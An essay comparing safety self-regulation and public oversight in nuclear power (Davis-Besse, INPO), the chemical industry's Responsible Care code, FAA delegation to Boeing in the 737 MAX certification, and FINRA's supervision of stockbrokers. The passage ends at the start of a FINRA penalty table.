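In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a cavity the size of a pineapple in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Tubes passing through the lid had cracked and leaked cooling water, and boric acid in the water had been eating away the steel for years. The lid was six inches thick, but at the cavity only a steel lining less than a third of an inch thick remained, and it had begun to bulge and crack. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water. If the backup systems had then failed too, a meltdown would have been likely.

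The public regulator's failure here is well documented. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) found that NRC inspectors had seen signs of the leak, such as acid deposits on the lid, without realising what they meant. The NRC inspected the plant less because it had consistently considered the owner, FirstEnergy, a "good performer". After cracked tubes were found at another plant, the NRC asked the operators of similar plants to inspect theirs by the end of 2001, which meant shutting down. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until it refuelled in March, and the two compromised on mid-February. The NRC underestimated the risk, according to GAO, and even its estimate exceeded the level it generally accepted.

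INPO's record on Davis-Besse is harder to judge because its ratings are secret. But there had been signs of the problem since at least 1998, and INPO's evaluations and warnings evidently did not prevent the damage. *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation* reports an NRC task force's conclusion that the NRC, the plant and the industry had all failed to follow up on relevant experience from other plants. This finding is uncomfortable for INPO, which the industry had created partly to do that follow-up.

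The kind of inspection may have been part of the problem. In the 1980s the NRC ran special inspections of how plants were managed, similar to INPO's evaluations but less thorough. One of them, at Davis-Besse in the summer of 1984, missed the risk of the extensive equipment failures that disabled a cooling system there soon afterwards. The NRC then switched to inspections that examined the hardware more closely. Good management and a good safety record are useful evidence, but someone still has to inspect equipment such as the reactor lid.

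Peer pressure was also too weak at plants other than Davis-Besse. In 1997 INPO concluded that the nuclear programme of Commonwealth Edison, the largest in the country, "has never run well", as Nuclear Engineering International reported. By then INPO had been evaluating American plants for well over a decade. The NRC was hardly more effective. GAO found in *Preventing Problem Plants Requires More Effective NRC Action* that the NRC had let safety problems persist at some plants because it relied on operators' promises to fix them.

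### Secrecy and candour

Critics of INPO most often object that the public cannot see its findings. A group campaigning to close a plant in New York complained to the NRC, in a letter by its co-chair, Walsh, that an industry group had become the industry's watchdog and was eliminating the public scrutiny that the law guaranteed.

GAO found some support for this in 1991. When the NRC learns of a problem that could affect several plants, it can publish an information notice. It was issuing about 90 a year, but over two years it had decided not to issue about 12 others because INPO had already warned the industry. In one case, three plants had had trouble with the same type of safety valve. INPO's warning reached all the operators, so the NRC's decision may have made no difference to safety, but people who lived near the plants had less chance of finding out about the problem. GAO recommended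 that the NRC publish its notices whether or not INPO had already covered the subject.

INPO defended the secrecy of its reports by arguing that publishing them would make staff less open with evaluators and lead companies to defend their reputations instead of admitting faults. Companies might also aim only for the legal minimum, because a public report criticising a safe plant for falling short of excellence could make it look dangerous.

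Confidentiality may make a control room operator more willing to mention a mistake. That argument fits the executives at Peach Bottom less well, since they knew INPO's reports were confidential but were still defensive for years and tried to keep the interview records from INPO. Secrecy also removed a source of pressure on them, because shareholders and neighbours could not ask about a rating they had never seen. The argument for secrecy is weaker still for INPO's warnings about equipment, because companies already have to report significant events to the NRC, and those reports are public. INPO could keep its conversations with staff confidential while the NRC published the technical facts.

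### Could INPO work without the NRC?

Peach Bottom suggests that it could not, at least with a company that doesn't care what its peers think. INPO can embarrass a chief executive but has no power to shut down a reactor. NEIL might supply some of that power by refusing to insure a bad plant. But the utilities sponsor NEIL, just as they pay for INPO, and they might hesitate to put one of their own out of business.

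The NRC also supports INPO indirectly. Companies fear each other's accidents partly because of how the government might respond, so they would have less reason to pay for INPO if the regulator were weak.

Having two inspectorates creates problems. One may relax because the other is there. In 1982 the NRC cut its special management inspections from ten a year to between three and six because INPO was doing similar work. INPO can also take the industry's side against the regulator. Energy Daily's *Industry slams NRC interference, Selin orders IG review* reports that INPO accused NRC staff of intruding on the management of many plants, and that the NRC's chairman asked for an independent investigation of the charge. INPO did not dispute the NRC's authority to regulate.

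The oil spill commission thought INPO worked as a supplement to strong public regulation. It also thought no government body could match the industry's expertise, which is a good reason to have both. American nuclear plants have never had INPO without the NRC, so the closest comparison for self-regulation alone may be the chemical industry, which adopted a common safety code with no sanctions for breaking it.

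## Chemicals: an industry code without sanctions

The American chemical industry wrote its safety code after a 1984 gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and another leak followed at the company's pesticide plant in West Virginia. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990, according to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). Polls also showed that people who didn't live near a plant did not distinguish between chemical companies. As in nuclear power, the mistakes of careless companies therefore damaged the reputations of careful ones.

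The industry's trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded by launching a programme called Responsible Care in 1988. The association's members ratified it in October 1989, and every member had to adopt it. The association wanted to improve members' safety and, through that, the industry's reputation. It also expected stricter regulation after the two leaks.

### What members promised

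Responsible Care began with ten broad principles, such as prioritising safety when planning new products and telling the public promptly about hazards. Six codes turned these into more than 100 management practices covering pollution, accidents, workers' health, transport, customers' use of products and relations with plants' neighbours.

The codes described what a company should do but set no results for it to achieve. For example, the pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could meet this requirement by redesigning its production process or by using less paper in its offices.

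Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the result, signed by its chief executive, to the association. No outsider had to check it. The association said it would expel a company that persistently ignored the code, but by 2000 it had never done so. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law partly explains the lack of sanctions, since it often restricts how far competitors can penalise one another for breaking an agreement. Expulsion would also have been a fairly mild punishment because, as Nash, who studied trade associations' environmental codes, notes, a company can benefit from an association's lobbying without belonging to it.

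The association relied mainly on embarrassment and advice. It held thousands of meetings a year, where well-run companies could identify those that lagged behind, press them to improve and show them how. Gunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, a report for Australia's Criminology Research Council, called the scheme far-reaching and sophisticated but found that it suffered from collective action problems.

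Those problems arise because the benefits of joining don't depend on complying. A company improves its reputation as soon as it joins, whereas compliance costs money and is hard for outsiders to check. Membership can also protect a company after an accident, because it can say that it was following accepted practice. A badly run company may therefore have more reason to join than a well-run one, and less reason to improve once it has joined.

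### Comparing members with everyone else

King and Lenox tested whether embarrassment and advice were enough. Since 1987, American factories above a certain size have had to report their releases of toxic chemicals to the Environmental Protection Agency. Their study used ten years of these reports, up to 1996, from 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 firms. Only 130 of the firms were members in 1990, and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants.

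Because some chemicals are far more dangerous than others, King and Lenox weighted each one by the size of spill that triggers an emergency report under federal law. That threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally release, and scored each plant by how far its releases were above or below that estimate.

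Members' plants were dirtier than expected for their size and type. In the main analysis, members also improved their scores more slowly than non-members. In a second analysis, of total releases before and after the code, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points from 1990, while members' rose by less than two. The whole industry cut its weighted releases by nearly half over the ten years, so members were getting cleaner, but hardly any faster than before the code.

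It is less certain that the code slowed members down. When King and Lenox adjusted for lasting differences between firms, the gap in members' relative scores was no longer statistically significant. This adjustment can detect an effect only from firms that joined or left during the period, and few did. King and Lenox therefore advise caution about claiming that the code did harm, but are more confident that it did not speed up members' progress.

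They also suggest that the code may have improved non-members more than members, by drawing the attention of campaigners and customers to companies that had not joined. This is speculation, but if it is right, comparing members with non-members would understate what the code achieved across the industry.

### Who joins

Companies chose whether to join, and this self-selection makes any comparison of this kind hard to interpret. Suppose old plants can cut their pollution by 2 percent a year and modern plants by 6 percent, and the code has no effect. Suppose also that the owners of old plants are keener to join because they need the good reputation more.

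| | Old plants | Modern plants | Average yearly cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 8 | 2 | 2.8 percent |
| Non-members | 2 | 8 | 5.2 percent |

Members appear to do much worse even though the code has had no effect on them. If the code helped every member cut one more percentage point a year, their average annual cut would rise only to 3.8 percent, and the code would still look harmful. If the owners of modern plants had been more eager to join, the code would have looked successful even with no effect.

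Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to correct for this. They used circumstances at a company's other plants that would push it to join but would not directly change pollution at the plant they were studying. Suppose Dow Chemical faces local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining then costs Dow less, because it has to do some of the work anyway. When Dow joins, its plant in Louisiana also comes under the code, for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. If the code works, pollution there should fall compared with similar plants whose owners had no such push.

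The method assumes that what Dow learns at its New Jersey plant does not make it cheaper to clean up its Louisiana plant. If engineers at one plant share a new technique with the other, the improvement will look like an effect of the code. Statistical tests can catch only some violations of this assumption. The method also can't be used for firms with a single plant, so Gamper-Rabindran and Finger ran a separate analysis with other measures, such as whether the firm had belonged to the association before the code existed.

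They found that the firms that joined tended to be those that had more trouble reducing pollution, as in the table. Correcting for this should have made the code look better. But in an early draft, which covered 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, members' plants still reduced their pollution relative to output no more than comparable plants did. In some versions of the analysis, their toxic air pollution was 7 to 9 percent higher. The final study, published in 2013 with 3,278 plants, estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent. Plants in that sample were reducing theirs by about 4 percent a year, so the increase equals roughly four years of reductions.

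The exact size of the increase is somewhat doubtful because it changed so much between versions. Both studies also lacked good data on each plant's output and relied largely on the number of employees, so a plant that doubled its output with the same staff would look dirtier even if it were better run. But neither study found that members did better, even though they handled self-selection in different ways.

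A safety code might increase pollution if companies that join feel less watched and put less effort into pollution control. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger mention that membership may lead to fewer government inspections and discourage boycotts. They also cite Givel, who used the association's once-confidential documents to argue that the programme was a publicity effort to hold off regulation. The statistics can't show what executives intended, but a company that joined for publicity would have had little reason to do more than the code required.

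### Outside auditors without emission limits

By 2002 the association had accepted that the code needed changing. Federal and state law had caught up with it. Quality Digest, a trade magazine, reported that only 25 percent of the code went beyond legal requirements, down from 87 percent in 1988. Performance had levelled off in some areas, and outsiders were calling for independent checks. Members argued hard about this, partly because 51 other national associations also had members who followed the code. When a reporter asked about Lenox's research that year, the association replied that it had already replaced the old codes with a modern management system, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

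*Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) describes the new rules. From 2005, accredited auditing firms had to examine each member's headquarters and plants, and every member had to complete its first audits by the end of 2007. Certificates last three years. An auditor checks that the company has a system for setting goals, measuring progress and correcting failures. The company chooses the goals, so it can pass without meeting any particular limit on emissions.

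In the final version of the study, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) compared members' plants before and after certification with non-members' plants over the same years, the method Hausman used for nuclear reactors. They had data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and corrected for self-selection. On average, certification had no statistically discernible effect on emissions. In the draft, pollution was falling in both groups of plants, members' plants still polluted more, and the rate of decline did not change after 2005.

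This result is evidence against the idea that outside audits alone would fix the programme, though it does not rule out a small benefit. Auditors also had less to add, because by the time certification arrived the law already required three-quarters of what the original code had asked for.

The evidence is more favourable for ISO 14001, the international environmental management standard on which the association modelled its own certification. Vidovic and colleagues reviewed the research, and the two studies they judged most systematic both found that certified plants reduced their pollution more than others. The two certificates' results may differ because those plants had sought ISO 14001 themselves, whereas the chemical association imposed its certificate on all its members, including reluctant ones. If so, certification may mainly help companies that already want to improve.

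### Accidents

Toxic releases are only one measure of safety, and the code exists because of an accident. A plant could release small amounts of chemicals every day and still be very well protected against an explosion. Its yearly releases would not reflect its emergency plans, which the code also covers.

The best independent evidence in the code's favour concerns accidents, and it comes from the same two researchers who found that membership increased pollution. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) studied 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001 and found that taking part improved safety. To correct for self-selection, the study used regulatory pressure over pollution, which makes a firm more likely to join but should not directly affect how often its plants have accidents.

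The two findings are compatible. An explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its own staff, so a manager who learns a better prevention method at an association meeting has good reason to use it. Most of the harm from routine pollution falls on other people. A code that spreads useful knowledge but carries no sanctions should therefore prevent accidents better than it reduces pollution. The studies found roughly this, although neither tested this explanation.

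Certification seems to have added little here too. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, by Li, Khanna and Vidovic, examined 1,136 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no significant average effect on the frequency or severity of accidents.

All accident studies are limited by the rarity of serious accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran explain in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* that employers must report an accident to the federal workplace safety agency if it kills at least one person or puts three in hospital. Most plants have no such accident in most years, so even a few thousand plants give researchers few cases to compare. Disasters on the scale of Bhopal are far too rare for such comparisons, and a fall in ordinary accidents does not prove that a disaster has become less likely.

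### The industry's own figures

The association's account is much more positive. A leaflet from the American Chemistry Council states that members reduced hazardous releases by 84 percent from 1989 to 2016. That large reduction probably did a lot of good, but the leaflet does not compare it with what non-members achieved over the same period. Lenox told the Duke Chronicle that the whole industry had been cleaning up, mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production.

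More recent figures mostly cover the years since 2017. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Safety By The Numbers* (2026) reports that members' rate of employee injuries and illnesses has fallen by 26 percent and their most serious category of process accidents, such as leaks and fires, by 24 percent. Emissions of hazardous air pollutants fell by only 6 percent, according to the council's *Cutting Emissions and Conserving Resources* (2025).

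In *Responsible Care Companies Deliver Third Consecutive Year of Record-Low Employee Safety Rate* (2026), the American Chemistry Council also claims that members are five times safer than American manufacturing as a whole and three times safer than the chemical industry overall. The second comparison is more relevant, but it again has the self-selection problem, because members tend to be large companies, which may have had lower injury rates without the code. An employee injury rate is also weak evidence of the risk to people who live near the plants.

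Outside auditors may not visit individual plants very often. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* lists about 1,200 member facilities subject to audits and just over 2,000 audits since 2004. If the number of facilities has stayed about the same, that averages fewer than two audits per facility in more than 20 years.

### Who could have enforced the code

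King and Lenox think the programme's main weakness was the lack of sanctions. They contrast it with INPO, the nuclear industry's inspectorate, which put more pressure on its members and had a federal regulator behind it. They suggest that a code like this needs "informed outsiders" who can find out what a company is doing and penalise it. These could be a public regulator, independent certifiers, or journalists and campaigners who publish companies' results.

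This is a hypothesis that they did not test. Later research on certification tests part of it, because the auditors were outsiders with access to the plants. But the auditors had no emission limits to enforce, and the association still did not expel companies that fell short. Twenty-one state legislators once asked it to expel three makers of flame retardants for breaking the code, according to SEJ's *Legislators Urge ACC To Expel Flame Retardant Firms*. As of 2013, the association had never expelled a member for non-compliance, according to Vidovic and colleagues.

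King and Lenox also doubt that a trade association is the right body to enforce such a code. Fishermen who agree to limit their catch are protecting the fish they depend on, so cheating hurts them directly. Chemical companies were protecting their reputation, and pollution hurt them only if the public noticed and blamed the industry. An association can influence public opinion without reducing pollution.

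Public law had fewer of these problems. Under the Clean Air Act, plants that emit certain hazardous pollutants must install controls matching those of the best plants of their kind, whether or not they belong to the association. Federal law also enabled outsiders to judge the code by requiring both members and non-members to publish their toxic releases. Members had filed their self-assessments privately, so King and Lenox could not have compared the two groups without the published data. They thought a similar study would be almost impossible in many other industries.

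## Aircraft: a public regulator that delegates checks to the manufacturer

Nobody may sell a new model of airliner in the United States until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified it. Unlike the chemical industry's association, the FAA has the legal power to refuse to approve a design, fine the manufacturer or ground its aircraft. But it leaves much of the checking to the manufacturer's employees, who act on the FAA's behalf. Commercial flying became very safe under this arrangement. The FAA also used it to certify the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed within five months, killing 346 people.

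### Three certificates and a private software standard

An airliner needs three approvals. A type certificate approves the design, and a production certificate confirms that the manufacturer can build to that design repeatedly. Each finished aircraft then needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the design and is safe to operate.

The FAA writes the legal requirements and often accepts private standards as a way of meeting them. For software it accepts DO-178C, a standard from RTCA, a non-profit organisation whose committees bring together manufacturers, airlines and government staff. Nobody can test flight software in every possible situation, so DO-178C requires evidence of how the developer wrote and checked it. The developer assesses how much harm a failure could do and assigns the software to one of five levels accordingly. Level A, for software whose failure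 could cause a crash, has 71 objectives, including tests that exercise every decision in the code. Level D has 26, and Level E, for software that cannot affect safety, has none.

This method has two weaknesses. The amount of checking depends on the developer's estimate of the harm a failure could cause, and the checks establish only that the software meets its requirements, which may themselves be unsafe. ARP4754A, a companion standard from the engineering society SAE International, covers the requirements for whole systems, and Boeing chose to follow it for the 737 MAX.

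Since 2005 the FAA has used a programme called Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) to delegate many of the decisions about whether this evidence satisfies the law. The manufacturer sets up a unit of its own employees who legally act for the FAA. These employees were called authorised representatives when the FAA was certifying the MAX. The FAA chooses which decisions to keep, and supervises and audits the unit. Boeing's representatives depend for their salaries on the company they are checking.

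The FAA delegates mainly because it lacks staff and detailed knowledge. According to View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*, a blog post that defends delegation, the FAA has roughly 400 certification engineers, while Boeing has at least 40,000 engineers. The FAA has delegated for more than 50 years, and most other countries' aviation authorities also delegate.

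### The safety record

Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, calculated that the risk of dying on a commercial flight worldwide fell from about one death per 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–1977 to one per 7.9 million in 2008–2017 and one per 13.7 million in 2018–2022. The last period includes both MAX crashes.

The American record was better still. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) reported one airline passenger death in more than ten years. That record ended in January 2025, when an army helicopter and an airliner collided over Washington, killing 67 people, though a fault in the airliner's design did not cause the accident.

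These figures are the best evidence for the system, but they don't show how much of the improvement came from certification, let alone from delegation. Engines also became more reliable, pilots trained in better simulators, and investigators published the causes of accidents so that other airlines could learn from them. Delegation is so common that there is no obvious group of countries without it for comparison. The record does show that a country can delegate a great deal of checking and still have very safe airliners.

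### What MCAS did

The 737 dates from 1967. To compete with a new Airbus model, Boeing fitted the MAX with larger engines and mounted them in a different position, which changed how the aircraft handled. According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to keep the handling consistent with earlier 737s. MCAS read a sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the angle was too steep, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

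At first MCAS worked only in sharp turns at high speed, which airline pilots rarely make. In March 2016, after flight tests showed poor handling near a stall at low speed, Boeing extended it to low speeds and let it move the stabiliser further. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. It could also activate again after the pilot had corrected it.

The age of the design affected how closely anyone examined this change. A completely new airliner must meet the latest safety rules, but a revised model can follow older ones in areas the revision does not affect. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing and the FAA had followed this rule, but that the rule did not require anyone to analyse how all the changes interacted. The FAA also exempted Boeing from installing a modern system for displaying faults to the crew, partly because of the cost.

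Boeing had a financial reason to make the MAX seem similar to the previous 737. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes a contract in which Boeing promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the older model. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the requirement could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million.

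The committee's Democratic staff wrote that report, and the committee's Republicans called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. Its harshest judgements deserve some caution, but many of its factual claims rest on Boeing's own emails and presentations. In the joint review, experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities reached many of the same conclusions about what went wrong.

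### How Boeing classified the risk

Aircraft engineers grade possible failures as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. The worse the effect, the less likely the failure must be. A hazardous failure must have a probability of no more than about one in ten million. A catastrophic one must be far rarer, and no single fault may cause it.

Boeing rated a false activation of MCAS no worse than hazardous because it expected pilots to notice and correct it quickly. If Boeing had rated the failure catastrophic, it could not have justified relying on one sensor.

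The calculation was also questionable. Boeing's safety assessment multiplied the chance that the system would fail by a one-in-a-thousand chance that the aircraft would be in a particular part of its flight envelope at the time. A system with a 1-in-10,000 chance of failing would then meet the target, because 1/10,000 × 1/1,000 is one in ten million. The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that this was not standard practice. In its view, the one-in-a-thousand figure came from guidance for choosing which flight tests to run and was not meant for calculating the risk of a failure.

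Boeing also had evidence against its assumption about pilots. In a simulator in November 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation and judged the result "catastrophic". The FAA assumed in its guidance that pilots would respond within about four seconds. This was one pilot in one test, but an airline pilot not expecting trouble might well be slower. Boeing recorded the test result in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018.

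### What the FAA knew and what it delegated

In June 2013, Boeing employees planned to present MCAS as an addition to an existing system called Speed Trim. They noted in their minutes that emphasising a new function might have a "greater certification and training impact". One of the authorised representatives agreed to the plan.

Boeing briefed some FAA staff about MCAS, though the Joint Authorities Technical Review could not establish how much they learned. Many of the formal documents were revisions of papers for the previous 737. The description of MCAS was scattered among them and did not make clear which sensors the system used or how far it could move the stabiliser. Boeing did not update its certification plans to describe the extension of MCAS to low speeds.

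On 30 March 2016, hours after Boeing's managers approved that extension, the company asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA agreed. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the officials who approved the request did not learn about the redesign until after the first crash. The FAA group that decided how much training pilots needed was therefore not fully aware of MCAS. The committee could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the approval of the extension with the request to the FAA.

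The FAA had meanwhile delegated much of the review to Boeing's unit. It initially handed over acceptance of about 40 percent of the MAX's certification plans and added more later. It kept responsibility for the MCAS safety documents at first, then delegated those too. The FAA office that supervised Boeing had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, with two technical staff for each aircraft programme. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people.

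Some of Boeing's representatives raised valid concerns about MCAS, but colleagues dismissed them and nobody passed them to the FAA. In 2015 one representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, after a test flight, a representative raised concerns about faulty sensor readings and about MCAS working against the pilot. At least four representatives also knew about the ten-second test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them reported it.

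Boeing's procedures discouraged such reports by requiring representatives to try to solve any difficulty inside the unit first. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of the representatives who responded said they had experienced "undue pressure". The FAA already had reason to worry. In a December 2015 settlement, it had made Boeing agree that the unit's two most senior people would not advocate for the company.

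One failure to report involved a known departure from the approved design. The MAX was supposed to alert pilots when the two sensors gave conflicting readings. In August 2017 Boeing noted that the alert did not work on most of the aircraft, because the software had made it depend on an optional display. A representative agreed to postpone the repair until 2020. Boeing did not tell the airlines, and Lion Air's manual still described the alert as if it worked.

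### The two crashes

On 28 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX flew to Jakarta with a newly fitted, refurbished sensor that gave false readings, and MCAS pushed the nose down. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit realised what was happening and told the crew to switch off the electric power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. The captain logged the warnings he had seen but did not record that the crew had switched off the power.

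A different crew flew the aircraft the next day. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots fought it and also had to attend to other alarms. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

In November the FAA ordered changes to the flight manual that told crews what to do if the stabiliser moved by itself, but it let the MAX keep flying. On 10 March 2019 a sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX failed soon after take-off. MCAS activated four times in about six minutes, and all 157 people on board died. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

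Maintenance and training may have contributed. Investigators rejected photographs that a Lion Air mechanic offered as proof of the sensor repair, and the Ethiopian captain had reportedly not trained on his airline's MAX simulator. But both Lion Air pilots had thousands of hours on 737s, and one faulty sensor should not have been able to set off this sequence.

### Was it delegation or concealment?

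The case against delegation is fairly strong. The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would probably have led to a safer design. The filings obscured MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, but an FAA engineer responsible for the system could have asked about it, as Boeing's own representative did. Delegation also helps explain why the warnings went no further, since the representatives who were supposed to monitor Boeing for the FAA worked for managers who wanted to avoid delay and extra training.

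Another view is that any regulator would have failed because Boeing did not share key information about MCAS. An official who thought MCAS worked only in rare high-speed turns had little reason to worry about it. Even Michael Teal, the Boeing chief project engineer who approved the 2016 redesign, told the House committee's staff that he had not known about the ten-second test, that MCAS used one sensor, or that it could activate repeatedly. If that is true, a regulator that relied on briefings from senior managers could have missed all three facts.

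But concealment is only part of the explanation, because Boeing had no legal duty to provide much of the missing information. According to AVweb, a 2021 audit by the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, found that the FAA seriously misunderstood MCAS even though it and Boeing had followed the established process. The process therefore needs changing even if everyone involved is honest.

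The FAA also did not always act on what it knew. It kept the MAX in service after the first crash. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported that FAA managers overruled their own technical experts and sided with Boeing in disputes over the rudder cables on the MAX and lightning protection on the Boeing 787. In a 2020 survey of the FAA's certification staff, 56 percent thought outside influence on the agency was too strong and was affecting safety. These are signs of regulatory capture, which better information alone would not fix.

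Abolishing delegation would not have solved the problem. The FAA had 24 engineers for all of Boeing's programmes, so it could not have examined everything itself, and it might have spent its time on routine paperwork instead of MCAS. The joint review team did not consider extensive delegation unsafe in itself, provided the regulator stayed involved. The FAA's worst mistake was probably delegating the safety review of MCAS, a new system that could move the aircraft's controls without the pilot's command, before the agency's own engineers understood it.

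### The 2020 Act

Congress responded to both problems in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems that can move the controls without a pilot's command. For critical design features, the FAA must check the assumptions about how pilots will behave before delegating the decision on compliance.

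The Act also requires the FAA to approve new members of a manufacturer's ODA unit and gives unit members government advisers to consult. Supervisors who interfere with the members' work can face civil penalties. These provisions address the problem at Boeing quite directly, though they depend on employees being willing to report their employer.

Carrying out the changes took time. In February 2021, an audit by the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General concluded that it was not yet clear whether the FAA's oversight could identify future high-risk problems at Boeing's unit. The audit made 14 recommendations, all of which the FAA accepted. Three years later, an expert panel created by the Act found that Boeing had reorganised the unit to reduce interference, but that managers could still retaliate against its staff through decisions about pay and lay-offs.

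### The door plug, and the return of delegation

In January 2024 a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, found that four bolts meant to hold the panel were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the panel for a repair, and there was no record of the work that would have shown the bolts had not been put back.

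This failure does not fit the argument against delegation very well. In November 2019 the FAA took back the authority to issue final airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft, so its own inspectors were signing them when this aircraft left the factory. A public inspector could not see missing bolts behind the wall of a finished cabin. More supervision of the repair, or a reliable record of it, would have been more likely to prevent the accident.

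According to View from the Wing, FAA officials nevertheless tried to return the job to Boeing in August 2023, but the Inspector General found that they had no objective criteria for the decision. Problems in 737 inspections were increasing, and the case for letting Boeing issue the 787's certificates again rested on only three inspections. The FAA had taken over issuing those certificates in 2022 because of production defects.

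The FAA delegated more carefully the next time. In May 2025 it renewed Boeing's ODA for three years. From September that year, Boeing and the FAA issued airworthiness certificates for the MAX and the 787 in alternating weeks. After eight months of data, FAA (2026) announced that the two had produced "comparable production quality findings", and Boeing took over issuing all these certificates on 20 July 2026. The agency says it will keep auditing Boeing's production and that its inspectors can now spend more time on problems earlier in the process. *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications* (Walsh, 2026) also reports the change.

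Alternating weeks is a sensible way to compare inspectors, because both groups see similar aircraft from the same factory. But the announcement includes no figures, and Boeing's staff knew that the FAA was comparing them. The test could not reveal defects that both groups missed, like the bolts, or design faults that every aircraft shares. Boeing's new authority covers only finished aircraft, and the company still cannot by itself approve the designs of the next two versions, the MAX 7 and MAX 10.

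## Stockbrokers: self-regulation under a government supervisor

Almost every American firm that trades shares for customers must belong to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit corporation. FINRA writes rules for these firms, inspects them, and can fine or expel them. Expulsion puts a firm out of the business, which neither INPO nor the chemical industry's association can do to a member. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties.

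### From a voluntary club to a compulsory one

New York traders agreed on fourteen rules in 1791 and barred anyone who broke them from future deals. For more than a century, stock exchanges policed their members in much the same way, with little government involvement. After the crash of 1929, Congress created the SEC to supervise the exchanges. But many dealers traded outside the exchanges, through informal networks. Congress later realised that the SEC was poorly equipped to regulate these dealers, as the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit recounts in *Alpine Securities Corporation v. Financial Industry Regulatory Authority* (2024).

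Congress passed the Maloney Act in 1938 instead of enlarging the SEC. The act let dealers form associations that registered with the SEC, wrote rules, and enforced both those rules and federal securities law against their members. The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) became the first such association in 1939. Its early rules required "high standards of commercial honor", and it generally treated a commission above 5 percent as unreasonable. Its successor, FINRA, still applies both standards.

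Brokers did not have to join the NASD, but its members could refuse non-members the discounts that dealers gave one another. Congress later tightened the system. Since 1975 the SEC has had to approve changes to the NASD's rules, and it can also add or delete rules itself. Since 1983 nearly all securities firms have had to join. In 2007 the NASD merged with the enforcement arm of the New York Stock Exchange to form FINRA.

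### Rules, inspections and penalties

To adopt a new rule, FINRA consults its members and the public, then files the text with the SEC. With limited exceptions, the rule takes effect only if the SEC approves it. FINRA's board includes representatives of member firms and the public.

FINRA's *2026 Annual Budget Summary* (2026) projects operating expenses of $1.22 billion and a workforce of 3,812, about 570 fewer than the year before, after a voluntary buyout. Member firms provide most of the money through fees based on their revenue, their trading and the number of brokers they employ, and none comes from taxpayers.

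A regulator that relied on fines for income would have a reason to impose more of them. FINRA therefore budgets as if it will collect none, and its *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies* explains that the board can spend fine money only on certain purposes, such as better surveillance systems and investor education. The opposite worry remains, that an organisation may be too lenient with the firms whose fees pay its staff.

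FINRA's *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026) reports about 3,200 member firms and 630,000 registered people. FINRA conducted 970 routine examinations of firms in 2025, roughly one for every three members. It also worked on more than 6,500 examinations and investigations prompted by specific concerns, and referred 1,729 cases to the SEC, other regulators or law enforcement.

A disciplinary case normally starts before a FINRA panel. The firm or broker can appeal to a higher body within FINRA, then to the SEC, which generally reviews the case for itself, and finally to a federal appeals court. The table combines the 2025 report with FINRA's *Key Statistics* for the earlier years.

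| Year | Firms expelled | People barred | People suspended | Restitution ordered ($ million) |
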